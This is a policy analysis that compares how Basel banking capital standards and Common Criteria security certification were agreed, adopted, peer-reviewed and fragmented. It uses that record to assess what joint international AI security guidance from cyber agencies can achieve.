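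Basel II, in 2004, kept the 8 per cent requirement but changed the weights. With their supervisor's approval, banks could now derive the weights from their own models, as they had been able to do for trading risks under a 1996 amendment. Basel II also added two more "pillars" to the capital rule, supervisors' reviews of each bank and public disclosure. Banks entered the financial crisis of 2007–09 with too much debt and too few assets that they could quickly turn into cash. In Basel III, which followed the crisis, the Committee asked from 2010 for more and better capital, a stock of liquid assets, and a leverage ratio that ignores risk weights. It completed the package in 2017 with limits on how much banks' models can reduce the requirement. Several countries have since delayed or rewritten those limits.

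### Agreement by consensus, enactment at home

Under its charter, updated in June 2018, the Basel Committee has no authority over any state and its decisions have no legal force (Basel Committee, 2018). *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance*, a legal study, adds that the charter is not a treaty and that the Committee has no legal personality. Its standards still become binding on banks through a fairly regular process.

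1. Experts from the member institutions draft it in working groups.
2. The Committee publishes the draft and normally gives anyone 90 days to comment. For standards, this step is compulsory.
3. The members, 45 central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, decide by consensus. Each sends someone senior enough to commit the institution. For major decisions, the Committee also seeks the endorsement of the members' governors and heads of supervision.
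4. Each jurisdiction enacts the standard through its own rule-making, by a deadline that the Committee sets for all of them. A member may go beyond the standard.
5. Other members review the result.

Consensus allows one determined member to hold up a text, which probably helps to explain why the standards leave national supervisors so many options.

Cyber agencies that co-seal AI guidance also agree on a text without legal force, but they stop there. The Basel Committee's charter commits its members to the fourth and fifth steps too. They can usually keep this commitment because many of them write or enforce bank rules at home. It is less reliable where a legislature has the final say, as the European Parliament did when it voted on the EU's version of Basel III.

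### One rule, several amounts of capital

The basic calculation takes one line:

Required capital = 8% × exposure × risk weight

A bank that lends a company 100 million at a risk weight of 100 per cent needs 8 million of capital. If the bank's own model gives a weight of 30 per cent, it needs 2.4 million.

Under Basel I, the risk weight for ordinary companies was 100 per cent, whether the borrower was a profitable utility or close to bankruptcy. Basel II's formula for corporate loans replaces that flat weight with one based on the bank's estimate of how likely the borrower is to default.

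1. The formula converts the estimate into a default rate for similar borrowers in a very bad year, one that should come once in a thousand. The result is about 3.4 per cent.
2. It multiplies this by the share of the money that the bank would lose in a default. In the simpler version of the approach, the supervisor sets that share at 45 per cent for an ordinary unsecured loan, which gives about 1.5 per cent of the loan.
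3. It subtracts the loss to expect in an average year, here a negligible 0.045 per cent.
4. It multiplies the remainder by about 1.6, because a loan with two and a half years to run has time to deteriorate. The result is about 2.4 per cent of the loan, or 2.4 million.

The bank's estimate of the default rate therefore matters a great deal.

| How the bank arrives at the weight | Risk weight | Capital for a loan of 100 million |
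|---|---|---|
| Basel I, any ordinary company | 100% | 8.0 million |
| Basel II model, 0.25% chance of default | 49% | 4.0 million |
| Basel II model, 0.10% chance of default | 30% | 2.4 million |
| Basel II model, 0.05% chance of default | 20% | 1.6 million |

Four banks could make the same loan, hold these four amounts and all comply. The last two amounts differ by half, but there is hardly any evidence to show which is right. Among a thousand such borrowers, one bank expects a default every year and the other expects one every two years, so they would need a long record of many similar companies to tell whose estimate is better.

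The weight also determines how strong a bank looks. With 2.4 million of capital behind this loan, a bank reports a capital ratio of 8 per cent at the lower weight and 2.4 per cent at the full weight. The 2017 limit on models narrows the gap by requiring a bank's total risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5 per cent of what the standard weights would give. A bank that held only loans like this one, at a standard weight of 100 per cent, would need at least 5.8 million of capital for each.

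### What happened to capital ratios after 1988

Ten years after the first accord, the Committee asked researchers from its members to assess it. Jackson, Furfine and colleagues (1999) reviewed more than 130 papers in *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* and collected the capital ratios of major banks in the G10 countries. The average ratio rose from 9.3 per cent in 1988 to 11.2 per cent in 1996. Countries whose banks had started near or below 8 per cent gained much more than those whose banks had started high, a pattern of catching up that Knill calls beta-convergence.

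Most of the improvement came from new capital rather than from less lending. Both capital and risk-weighted assets grew in 73 per cent of the 96 cases studied, each covering one country's banks in one year. Risk-weighted assets fell in about a quarter of the cases, including Sweden during its banking crisis and the United States around its early-1990s recession.

It is less clear whether the accord caused the rise. Investors may have been demanding more capital anyway, and supervisors in some countries, including Britain and the United States, set higher requirements for individual banks. Most researchers therefore compared banks near the minimum with banks well above it, expecting regulation to affect the weaker ones more. A study of 94 British banks between 1989 and 1995 found that those under regulatory pressure raised their capital ratios by 0.44 percentage points more per quarter than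 the others. In the United States, the difference was 2 to 8 percentage points a year from 1991 to 1993. A study of 154 Swiss banks found only a tiny effect.

Jackson and colleagues conclude that none of these papers proves the case, because investors also press weak banks to rebuild their capital and no study had a comparison group of banks without any requirement. The American results are also hard to attribute to Basel alone. *Capital Requirements and Bank Behavior* (2008), a later article with nearly the same title, points out that Congress passed a banking law three years after the accord whose effects are difficult to separate from Basel's. That law obliged supervisors to act when a bank's capital ratio fell below set levels, so the largest estimates come from a country where a binding statute backed the voluntary standard. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a clear and actively enforced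 standard may also have made it easier for investors to exert pressure. This seems right, though it means the enforcement mattered as much as the standard.

The review also covers a period before 1981 when American supervisors judged how much capital each bank should hold but set no formal minimum. That is closer to the position of the agencies that issue AI guidance. Of three studies of banks between 1963 and 1975, two found no reliable sign that falling short of the supervisor's judgment led banks to add capital. The third found a strong effect, which its critics attributed to limits on interest rates at the time. The studies are old and their methods are simple. However, supervisors could inspect these banks' books, and no cyber agency can routinely inspect companies that use AI agents.

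Banks also learned to meet the ratio without reducing their risk. Under Basel I a bank needed 8 million of capital against a very safe loan of 100 million, even if its managers thought 2 million would do. It could sell the safe loan to investors, keep a riskier one with the same weight, and report the same ratio. Banks commonly sold loans through securitisation, packaging them and selling claims on the package. By March 1998 the ten largest American bank holding companies had about $200 billion of such securities outstanding, not counting mortgages, equal to more than a quarter of their risk-weighted loans on average. Jackson and colleagues stress that banks had other reasons to securitise, but thought the practice was starting to make the reported ratio less meaningful for some banks.

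### What the banks' own models produced

Basel II was partly a response to this problem, since weights that followed actual risk would give banks less reason to sell their safest loans. It also made the ratio depend on each bank's judgement. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) summarises a study of how much those judgements differed. The Committee used supervisory data from more than 100 major banks and asked 32 large international banks for their risk estimates for the same set of governments, banks and companies.

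Most of the variation in average risk weights came from differences in what the banks owned, as the rules intend. The 32 banks ranked the borrowers in much the same order, but they disagreed about the absolute level of risk. This disagreement moved the capital ratios of some outliers by as much as 2 percentage points either way from a benchmark of 10 per cent. American Banker's *Investors Must Look Beyond Banks' Capital Ratios* reports that 22 banks stayed within one point of the benchmark, but that in the extreme case two banks with the same assets and capital could report ratios of 8 and 12 per cent.

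The banks' risk estimates were closest for companies and furthest apart for governments. Governments rarely default, so banks have few cases from which to estimate the chance of default or the resulting loss. Stefan Ingves, the Committee's chairman, said the "considerable variation observed warrants further attention".

A swing of 2 points is about as large as the average gain in capital ratios between 1988 and 1996. The comparison is rough, because only outliers swing that much and the earlier ratios did not rest on credit models. Still, an investor in 2013 who saw one bank report 10 per cent and another 12 could not be sure that the second was safer.

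Some of this variation is deliberate. The Basel Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets for market risk in the trading book* explains that the standards give banks and supervisors some flexibility in measuring risk, and treats some diversity in models as desirable. If every bank used the same model, they would all make the same mistake at once. Later evidence from Europe is also less troubling. The European Banking Authority (EBA) compared EU banks' models in 2020 and attributed most of the variation in risk weights to real differences between the banks' assets. But doubts persisted, and *Variability in risk-weighted assets* (Bastos e Santos, Esho and colleagues, 2020) sought better ways to measure the problem, proposing to compare banks' figures with ones implied by market prices.

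### Adoption outside the Committee

Countries outside the Committee have no obligation to follow its standards, and most had no say in them, but many adopted Basel I anyway. Jackson and colleagues counted around 100 countries by 1999, and Jones and Zeitz (2017), in *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards*, cite a figure of more than 120 by 2005.

Jones and Zeitz measured how much of the later standards these countries had adopted. They used surveys in which the Financial Stability Institute, which helps supervisors apply the standards, asked regulators outside the Committee which parts they had put into final rules. The data cover 100 jurisdictions up to 2015. Jones and Zeitz divided Basel II into ten parts and Basel III into eight.

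| | Basel II | Basel III |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictions with at least one part | 71 of 100 | 41 of 100 |
| Average number of parts adopted | 3.52 of 10 | 1.34 of 8 |
| Jurisdictions with most parts | 15 had eight or more | 5 had six or more |

Although 71 per cent of countries could be counted as implementing Basel II, the average jurisdiction had adopted only about a third of it. Regulators mostly chose the simpler parts. Only 19 of the 100 jurisdictions let banks use their own models for any kind of risk, and that number had not grown since 2010.

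The true figures are probably even lower, because the survey was voluntary and a regulator that had done nothing had less reason to reply. The answers also cover only published rules, and Jones and Zeitz draw no conclusions about whether banks obeyed them.

Selective adoption can be a sensible choice. Basel I is about 30 pages long, Basel II more than 300 and Basel III more than 600, and the later standards are designed for countries with credit rating agencies, deep capital markets and expert supervisors. Ethiopia kept Basel I partly because it lacked the staff and money for anything more. Many poorer countries already required more capital than the Basel minimum, as did more than a third of African regulators, and their banks often held more than the rules required because business there was volatile. A regulator that skips the modelling rules and keeps a high flat requirement may well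 have safer banks than one that adopts all ten parts. That regulator would still rank as a laggard on Knill's delta-convergence, which measures distance from a model.

East Asia has clearer cases of governments that adopted the rules without following them in practice. Jones and Zeitz cite later work on Malaysia and Thailand by Andrew Walter, who developed the idea of mock compliance. Powerful families who owned banks there fought disclosure rules that would have revealed how much the banks lent to related companies. In South Korea, where the state had long steered credit to favoured industries, Basel I met strong resistance. In China, factions within the party and state that benefited from politically directed lending opposed it too, and serious implementation began only after the Asian financial crisis had alarmed the leadership. China's big state-owned banks later championed Basel II,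 which helped them attract foreign investors and expand abroad. Between the 1990s and the 2000s, the interests of the people who had to apply the rules in China changed more than the Basel text did.

Jones and Zeitz (2019) note in *Financial convergence in the financial periphery* that scholars have also documented mock compliance among the Committee's own members.

### How members grade each other

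In January 2012 the governors and heads of supervision approved a peer assessment system, the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP). One part of the programme tracks whether members adopt the standards on time. In the other part, officials from member countries compare a jurisdiction's published rules with the Basel text, component by component, and judge how much each deviation matters. The Basel Committee's *RCAP Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* explains that all members contribute to the programme, so members that assess others are also assessed themselves. The four grades are compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant and non-compliant, and the Committee publishes the reports.

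According to *Basel Committee at 50*, an article from the Indian research institute NCAER, some members kept their distance from the reviews at first, partly because their banks resented the extra burden. Some complained that the assessments were too mechanical. The reviews also exposed ambiguities in the standards that the Committee might never have noticed if it had only published texts.

On 5 December 2014, the Basel Committee published its assessments of the EU and the United States. The European review covered the nine EU countries that were Committee members (*Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union*, 2014). The grades below come from two Committee reports, both titled *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)*, one for the EU and one for the United States.

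| Grade | EU components | US components |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 8 | 7 |
| Largely compliant | 4 | 4 |
| Materially non-compliant | 1 | 2 |
| Non-compliant | 1 | 0 |
| Overall | Materially non-compliant | Largely compliant |

The EU's worst grade was for its rules on derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Basel III requires banks to hold capital against the risk that the other party to such a contract becomes less creditworthy, but EU law exempted certain contracts, according to Open Risk Manual's *BCBS D300*. The EU's rules on banks' credit models were materially non-compliant. The American weak points were securitisation and the standard method for trading risks. Every other jurisdiction reviewed by then had received the top grade, according to *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*, a commentary from the Brussels think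 tank Bruegel.

A poor grade carried no fine or loss of membership. Its immediate effect was embarrassment, which the EU could tolerate. The Lincoln Daily News reported that the Committee had no power beyond "naming and shaming". Correcting the problems would also have been slow. The rating agency Fitch said that fixing all the major issues would require changes to the EU's capital regulation, though it thought this would help restore investors' confidence in risk-weighted assets (The Global Treasurer, *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch*, 2014). European authorities did commit to moving closer to the standards, and had already arranged to phase down some of their lenient treatment of government debt.

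The grades understate the programme's effect because members often changed their rules before the report came out. By the end of 2016 the Committee had reviewed all its members' capital rules. According to Investment Executive, a Canadian financial newspaper, assessors had found more than 1,000 deviations, and members corrected most of them during the assessments. That is roughly fifty deviations per review, since the nine EU countries were reviewed together. The total doesn't measure how serious the deviations were, and members may have fixed the easy ones and kept those that mattered most to their banks, as the EU did with derivatives.

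Even so, this is the best evidence in the Basel record that a voluntary regime changed binding rules. Each review started with a baseline list of differences, and countries made the corrections while foreign officials were asking about those differences, so another cause is unlikely. The evidence covers only the rules. A country could earn the top grade while its supervisors approved generous models, which is why the Committee also studied how banks calculate their risk weights.

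The Basel Committee's *RCAP assessment schedule for member jurisdictions* (2025) lists completed rounds on liquidity, stable funding and large exposures, and a new round on the leverage ratio and the revised risk weights that began in 2025. Member jurisdictions account for 90 per cent of the world's banking assets, according to the Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* (2025). The Committee reports that, with few exceptions, members have announced that their banks must apply the final Basel III standards by April 2027. It leaves Russia out because its information on Russia dates from 2021.

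### Why countries comply, and what AI security has in common

Banks have to borrow constantly, and lenders look at their capital. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a common capital ratio made it easier for markets to put pressure on weak banks across borders. Rating agencies add to this pressure. Jones and Zeitz quote Fitch's complaint that Colombian banks trailed international peers because Colombia had not fully aligned its rules with Basel III. This pressure depends on a number that outsiders can compare, even if it is imperfect. AI security has no such number, so outsiders have only suppliers' own answers to questionnaires.

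Supervisors also feared that other countries would shut out their banks. The US Federal Reserve may license a foreign bank only if the bank's home authorities supervise the whole group comprehensively, and in the 2000s American and European regulators used the Basel standards as a common reference for judging this. Research that Jones and Zeitz cite found that Taiwan and South Korea adopted Basel I largely because their regulators worried about losing access to foreign markets. They also quote an Indian central bank official, who warned in 2015 that looser rules at home would damage Indian banks' reputation and disadvantage them against foreign competitors. The threat has weakened somewhat since the financial crisis because the EU and the United States have come to distrust each other's versions of Basel III.

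AI guidance has no equivalent penalty. No government is known to bar a foreign company because the cyber agency in its home country has not signed joint guidance. Public purchasing comes closest, since a defence ministry can refuse a supplier that ignores its AI security terms. But a refusal penalises only that supplier and gives the supplier's government little reason to change its own rules.

Domestic politics matters at least as much. Jones and Zeitz argue that large international banks tend to gain from the standards, which ease their expansion abroad and may let them use their own models, while small and weakly capitalised banks tend to lose. The big banks also lobbied hard over the content of Basel II. Governments that direct credit to chosen industries have reason to resist rules that assume arm's-length supervision. The parallel with AI is fairly close, since uniform safeguards suit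 multinationals but mainly add costs for small firms without security staff. Large companies could become the guidance's most useful advocates, though they would presumably favour a version that suits their existing products.

Jones and Zeitz tested some of these explanations in their 2019 paper by asking whether a country outside the Committee adopted more of Basel II when the countries it was connected to had adopted more. They measured four kinds of connection: foreign banks entering the country, its own banks abroad, shared membership in networks of supervisors, and competition for investors. They use Colombia and Madagascar as examples, which each hosted six foreign-owned banks in 2008. Colombia, whose foreign banks came from Germany, Spain, Britain and the United States, had adopted six of Basel II's ten parts, while Madagascar, whose foreign banks came from France, Mauritius and Mali,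 had adopted one.

Across 96 countries in 2008, a country's adoption of the Basel rules was most strongly linked to adoption by fellow members of its supervisors' networks. When those members had adopted one more part of the rules on average, the country had adopted about 1.1 more. The figure was about 0.6 for adoption in countries where its own banks operated. Foreign banks entering the country, the link in the Colombian example, made no clear difference after accounting for the other links. Neither did trade ties, which Jones and Zeitz included as a check. Countries with deeper financial markets or more concentrated banking sectors also adopted more, by similar amounts.

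The results vary with the sample and the model. By 2013 the Committee had admitted many of the larger economies, and among the 65 countries left in the sample only competition for investors still had a clear effect. The link through banks abroad also disappeared in some alternative models. Because neighbours influence each other, a simple regression cannot fully separate a country's influence on its peers from their influence on it.

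If the finding about networks holds, it is the most encouraging one for AI security, because the cyber agencies also have close networks. The Five Eyes agencies were cooperating long before they began writing about AI. But bank supervisors persuaded by foreign colleagues can often write the rule themselves, which cyber agencies cannot do. Jones and Zeitz also cannot tell whether supervisors learned from evidence or simply copied colleagues they respected.

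AI security has no equivalent of peer assessment, and most of the joint texts are too loosely worded to grade. The European standard that grew out of the British code would be easier to assess against. The agencies could begin with their own governments, comparing what each one requires of the AI agents that its departments buy and run. That would need no new power over private companies, and it would produce the first published baseline for measuring later change.

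## How such regimes fragment

The Common Criteria arrangement dates from 1998 and the Basel Committee from the mid-1970s, and neither has held together completely. Members have narrowed what they share, postponed commitments, or set up parallel arrangements. Fragmentation, the splitting or narrowing of a shared regime, takes five forms.

- Narrower scope: members keep the regime but apply it to fewer things.
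- Exit: a member leaves, or gives up part of its role.
- Delay: members agree on a rule and then start it years apart.
- Selective adoption: a member takes the parts that suit it and drops the rest.
- Rival schemes: some members set up another regime for the same purpose.

Fragmentation requires that countries once shared something and that at least one of them moved away from it. Countries can differ without this happening. China certifies products against the same standard as the arrangement's members, but it never joined the arrangement, so it did not split from them. There is plenty of evidence of fragmentation for certificates and bank capital, and much less for AI security.

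### Recognition shrinks from EAL4 to EAL2

Until 2014, members of the Common Criteria arrangement recognised each other's certificates up to EAL4, the level that Windows 2000 reached, but EAL4 did not mean the same thing everywhere. Slides from CARDIS (2012), a smart card research conference, list consistency between national schemes and laboratories as a challenge that mattered more "as more countries issue certificates". According to the slides, EAL4 might also mean one thing for a smart card and another for a much larger product. A laboratory can try most of the known attacks on a chip, but not on an operating system with millions of lines of code.

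The members met in Paris on 17 September 2012 and agreed on a remedy. Under the CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement*, agencies, vendors and laboratories from several countries would write protection profiles together, and governments would use these collaborative profiles when buying products. Laboratories in different countries that test a firewall against the same detailed profile should get comparable results. Every member supported collaborative profiles, but two, which the committee did not name, objected to limiting recognition to EAL2 for products without one. The committee planned more workshops to persuade them.

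The evaluation laboratory atsec also objected, pointing out that a government that needed a deeper evaluation of an unusual product could no longer share the full cost with other members (atsec, 2012). The post quoted the evaluator Yi Mao, who argued that a product might lack a protection profile only because its vendor had invented something new. A year later, atsec (2013) counted 119 protection profiles on the arrangement's website, none of them collaborative. It blamed the members for never specifying how competent schemes and laboratories had to be, and for checking them too loosely. Laboratories earn more from deeper evaluations, so atsec had a reason to dislike the cap, but anyone could check its count.

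The members wrote the cap into the 2014 arrangement anyway. According to BSI, certifications already in progress and updates to old certificates could stay under the EAL4 rule until 8 September 2017.

In 2002, fifteen countries accepted the EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000. Today, other members would recognise the evaluation of a comparable product only up to EAL2 unless a collaborative profile covered it. Downs and colleagues would expect this change, since members that could not enforce a demanding commitment settled for an easier one. However, where a collaborative profile exists, members now share more specific tests.

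The profiles have come slowly. Common Criteria's *News and Events* lists them for network devices, firewalls, disk encryption, databases, dedicated security components and printers. Keeping them current is also a problem. At the 2026 ICCC, the field's main conference, a speaker from Oracle gave a talk subtitled "Because 2020 Was a While Ago" on updating the database profile.

### Britain and New Zealand stop issuing certificates

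Britain helped found the Common Criteria arrangement but stopped issuing certificates under it on 1 October 2019. The NCSC's *Common Criteria* page gives usefulness and cost as the reasons. The NCSC thought evaluating individual products was becoming less important relative to good development, sound system design, knowing what is happening on a network, and reacting quickly to threats. British buyers and developers also showed little demand for certification. Britain still accepts other members' certificates and helps write collaborative profiles.

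New Zealand ran a joint certification authority with Australia until it gave up its issuing role, leaving Australia to carry on alone. The arrangement announced the change in November 2022, with effect from October 2021, and said it better reflected how much work New Zealand was putting in.

Both were partial exits, which an arrangement like this one makes tempting because a vendor can take its product to any issuing country, and a government can accept the result without paying for a scheme of its own. This may partly explain the weak British demand. For the same reason, a departure does little damage as long as enough other countries keep issuing. Eighteen countries issued certificates in both January 2019 and March 2023, because Poland and Qatar had made up for the two departures. Total membership rose to 36 by August 2025, five more than the arrangement's own members page shows. All five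 of the newest members only accept certificates.

The British decision matters for AI security because the same centre has signed all the joint AI texts. It had already concluded that certifying ordinary products was a poor use of its money. AI agents change more than ordinary products do, so the centre seems unlikely to lead a certification scheme for them.

### The EU turns the standard into law

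The EU instead made the standard firmer, which strained the arrangement more than either departure did. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* created the EUCC, a certification scheme based on the Common Criteria that has applied in every member state since 27 February 2025. Vendors can still choose whether to certify a product, but the rules for doing so are now EU law. National schemes had a year to finish evaluations already under way. According to atsec's *One Year of EUCC*, they stopped issuing new national certificates at the start of March 2026.

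Little changed in substance within Europe when the EUCC replaced SOG-IS, an older agreement under which European governments recognised each other's certificates. Pierre-Jean Verrando, who administers an industry group that supports the new scheme, said in ENISA's *Voices of EU Cybersecurity Certification* (2025) that there was "no real difference" in policy between the two. ENISA is the EU's cyber security agency, and the publication collects interviews with people who run the scheme.

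Outside Europe, the question was who may issue a certificate. The Common Criteria arrangement rules out purely commercial certification bodies, whereas the EU scheme lets private companies certify products at its lower level, "substantial", and, with a national authority's permission, at its upper level, "high". Germany and France have kept their public certifiers, while Sweden has moved furthest toward private certification. Its defence procurement agency issued certificates under the arrangement for years, but told ENISA that it had no plans to issue them under the EU scheme and would leave the work to the market. If nothing else had changed, the arrangement's other members would no longer have had to accept Swedish certificates.

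The regulation also fits poorly with the Common Criteria arrangement, which has no legal force. Under Article 44, a non-EU country must conclude a mutual recognition agreement with the Union for its certificates to count under the scheme. To qualify, it must have, among other things, an independent public authority with powers to investigate and a penalty system that deters offenders. Members of the arrangement have never made comparable promises to each other. According to the preamble, the new agreements should replace the current ones, which member states may continue "for a limited period" of unspecified length.

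Industry anticipated the problem. Eurosmart (2023), which represents makers of smart cards and other security hardware, called international recognition "a significant uncertainty" and asked governments to uphold the arrangement until the EU had an equivalent. Recognition mattered to laboratories such as atsec, which had completed about 238 evaluations under the Swedish, German and Italian schemes. Of those products, 52, or more than a fifth, appeared on the list of products approved for American government buyers. The share for European certificates as a whole is probably lower, since atsec is only one company and has an American office.

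### How the two schemes have co-existed since March 2025

In March 2025, a month after the EU scheme began, the Common Criteria arrangement published the conditions under which its members would recognise EU certificates. Under these conditions, the public body that belongs to the arrangement licenses the private certifier and its laboratories and oversees their work, so foreign governments still rely on a fellow member. In Sweden, atsec expected to issue certificates as a licensee of the national scheme it had worked with since 2009. The Dutch authority also licenses certifiers and laboratories, and ICCC's *Netherlands Update and Oversight on CCRA-Recognised Certification* (2026) describes the authority's supervision as risk-based.

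Certificates have followed, and ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Certificates* page lists 112. TrustCB, a Dutch private certifier, issued six between August 2025 and January 2026, according to its *EUCC Certificates* (2025). One was for a Cisco appliance, one for Huawei routers and four for NXP chips. Global certification data also show the two schemes operating side by side. Of 20 certificates dated between 14 May and 1 June 2026 in sec-certs' *Common Criteria* database, 13 came from the EU scheme and seven from the United States, Japan and Malaysia. The EU count makes the scheme look healthier than it is, because 11 of the 13 cover versions of a single French product family for identity documents.

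None of these lists records how often foreign governments have accepted or refused EU certificates, but they do show that recognition depends on the assurance level, a limit the co-existence conditions cannot remove. The Cisco and Huawei certificates are at EAL2, within the arrangement's cap. The NXP chips reached EAL4 or EAL5, but members outside Europe have to recognise them only up to EAL2 unless a collaborative profile applies. A chip maker's EU certificate is therefore recognised at a higher level in France than in the United States, as was the case under SOG-IS.

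The bridge has been harder to run than to design. ICCC's *Scheme Update of the Italian Certification Body* (2026) mentions difficulties in licensing laboratories that EU authorities have already accredited. EU members do not apply their own law uniformly either. Christin Hartung-Kümmerling of Germany's BSI told ENISA that countries attach slightly different meanings to "prior approval" and "general delegation", the two routes by which a private certifier may work at the upper level, and that this will make it harder for them to review each other. European Accreditation's *Workshop on Regulation (EU) 2024/482*, held in April 2026, was about accreditation bodies that still judged laboratories differently after two years. Binding law has not ended divergence within the EU, but it gives members procedures for dealing with it.

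Vendors and officials have not settled whether the result is a split. At the Rome conference in autumn 2026, ICCC's *2026 CC Statistics Report* (2026) considered whether the EU scheme had added to fragmentation, and ICCC's *Common Criteria Challenges in Mutual Recognition* (2026), subtitled "Is It Getting Any Better?", brought together officials from inside and outside the scheme. The EU scheme is best described as a parallel scheme built on the same standard, with recognition across the two depending on a paper without legal force and on a period that EU law calls limited.

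### Three timetables for the last part of Basel III

International banking standards have fragmented mostly through delay. The Basel Committee finished its post-crisis package in December 2017 and asked members to start applying it in January 2022. When the pandemic began, the governors who oversee the committee moved the date to January 2023. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States all missed the new date.

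| | Position by the start of 2026 | Main departures from the Basel text or timetable |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Most of the package in force since January 2025 | Trading-risk rules postponed twice, to January 2027; exemptions for some derivatives kept; limit on banks' models softened for some loans until 2032 |
| United Kingdom | Start set for January 2027 | Fourth start date; regulator also proposed waiting until 2028 for banks' own models of trading risk |
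| United States | No final rule | 2023 proposal abandoned; regulators preparing another |

Unlike the usual case of a country watering down a standard, the 2023 American proposal would have gone beyond the Basel text by ending the use of banks' own models for credit risk. Regulators estimated that it would raise large banks' core capital requirements by about 16 per cent, and bank lobby groups bought television advertising against it. In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, outlined a version that would have raised the requirement for the very largest banks by about 9 per cent. Neither version became a rule, and the leadership that took over in 2025 started again.

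One country's delay then justified another's. When Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority moved its start date to January 2027, it said it wanted to see what the United States would do. The European Commission similarly held back the trading-risk rules, saying that European banks would otherwise have to hold more capital than American competitors for the same trades. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett list competition among the mechanisms that spread policies, but here hesitation in one large market was enough for competition to slow adoption.

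The Basel Committee has said that nearly all members will apply the final standards by April 2027. This is consistent with fragmentation because a count of members gives the United States the same weight as any other jurisdiction, even though several of the world's largest banks are American.

### The split over cryptoassets

The Committee's standard on cryptoassets has divided its members more openly. Under the December 2022 text, a bank that holds an unbacked asset such as Bitcoin must give it a risk weight of 1,250 per cent. The arithmetic is simple:

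8% × 100 million × 1,250% = 100 million

The bank has to fund the whole holding with capital, compared with 8 million for an ordinary corporate loan of the same size at the standard weight. The standard also caps a bank's total holdings of the riskier group. That group includes tokens that run on open blockchains, such as stablecoins, which are meant to keep a fixed value against a currency.

Members were to apply the standard from January 2025, but the Committee later postponed it by a year. The EU adopted interim rules that give unbacked cryptoassets the full weight. By the end of 2025 neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had implemented the standard, and the American government was encouraging banks to take part in the stablecoin market. In November 2025 the Committee announced it would speed up a review of parts of the text.

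The dispute over cryptoassets is about whether the agreed rule is right, whereas supervisors who postpone the capital package still say they accept it. Ordinarily, the Committee's reviewers point out deviations and members correct them. In this case the holdouts were large enough that the Committee looked again at its own text. That may be sensible, since the stablecoin market was much larger in 2025 than the Committee had in mind in 2022. But it also gives members reason to think that a jurisdiction with a large enough market can get a standard reopened by not applying it.

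### Delay as a form of bank power

*The Power of Delay* (Mitchell 2021) offers an explanation for such patterns that does not depend on lobbying. It distinguishes instrumental power, which banks exercise by campaigning and giving money, from structural power, which they have because the economy needs them. If a country's companies borrow mainly from banks, its government has to protect those banks whether or not anyone asks it to. The government is less bound to do so where companies raise most of their money by selling shares and bonds.

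The two kinds of power usually occur together, which makes them hard to tell apart. Mitchell therefore studied the 2011 Basel III accords, which gave every Committee member the same list of new rules at once. Mitchell collected data on when each member put each component into force between 2011 and 2019. Countries with bank-based systems adopted the rules that suited banks faster and the others more slowly.

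If that is right, a country can in effect rewrite a standard by delaying parts of it. It can eventually adopt every component, and so count as compliant, while its banks benefit from the favourable parts for years before the unfavourable ones take effect. A single compliance date or an average delay would not show this.

The finding is an imperfect guide to the present disputes. Many of the Committee's bank-based members are EU countries, which adopt most capital rules through the same EU laws, so they are not fully independent cases. The period studied also ends before the dispute over the 2017 package, which the United States has been the slowest large member to adopt. American companies rely more on capital markets than European ones do, so Mitchell's structural argument predicts that the United States would move faster than Europe. Direct lobbying and a change of government fit the American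 delay better.

There is a rough parallel in AI security. A government that depends on a few AI companies for growth, defence and its own software has a reason to go easy on them, even if they never ask it to. But joint guidance has no deadlines and countries never promised to apply it, so they cannot be late. If a government did delay, the only sign would be that no ministry or standards body took up the guidance, and an outside observer could not distinguish that from a considered decision to leave it voluntary.

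### What the AI signatures show

Eighteen countries backed the first joint AI text in 2023, and four backed the latest, in August 2026. This drop is not good evidence that the coalition is falling apart, because the count has moved between four and about eight, without a trend, since the first two texts. The first text was also unusual. It was a general statement of principle, published weeks after Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety, and was partly meant to attract many backers. A technical paper on data or industrial control systems needs partners who have worked on the subject.

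A smaller list of signatories is evidence of a split only if someone was asked to sign and refused. Agencies do not publish their invitations, so outsiders cannot know whether this happened.

The absence of American agencies from the August paper is harder to dismiss, because they had led or joined most of the earlier texts. Possible reasons include disagreement, different priorities and reduced capacity, since the US agency CISA lost roughly a third of its staff during 2025. None of the agencies appears to have explained the change. The American agencies had not lost interest in the subject. They kept publishing about AI agents in the autumn of 2026, but without allied signatures and in their own vocabulary of "super intelligence". The new vocabulary is a small but real divergence.

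Selective adoption is better documented. In the clearest example, the British government's code of practice kept the structure of the 2023 guidelines but left out secure default settings and free audit logs, the demands that would have cost suppliers most.

### Splits on the record

The Five Eyes split publicly in February 2025, when about sixty countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris. Australia, Canada and New Zealand signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. In the same month, the British centre co-signed France's paper on AI risk with Canada and others. The technical agencies kept working together despite the political disagreement, which supports Slaughter's view that networks of officials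 can operate somewhat apart from foreign ministries.

In January 2026 the United States announced its withdrawal from 66 international organisations. They included the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build cyber security skills and institutions, and a European centre that studies hybrid threats such as sabotage and disinformation. Neither body writes the joint AI texts, and the list did not include the Common Criteria arrangement or the Basel Committee. The withdrawal mainly hurts countries outside the inner circle. They can still download the guidance, but a forum that could have helped them apply it has lost its richest member.

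The sharpest split of 2026 was over access to the AI models themselves. In June Anthropic said it had received a US directive barring all foreign nationals from its Mythos 5 model and from Fable 5, a restricted version launched publicly only days earlier. According to *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, the company suspended access to both models to comply. The report mentions no exception for allies. Anthropic had said in April that its Mythos models were unprecedentedly good at finding software vulnerabilities. The Five Eyes agencies' joint call to action of 22 June advised organisations to build AI tools into their defences.

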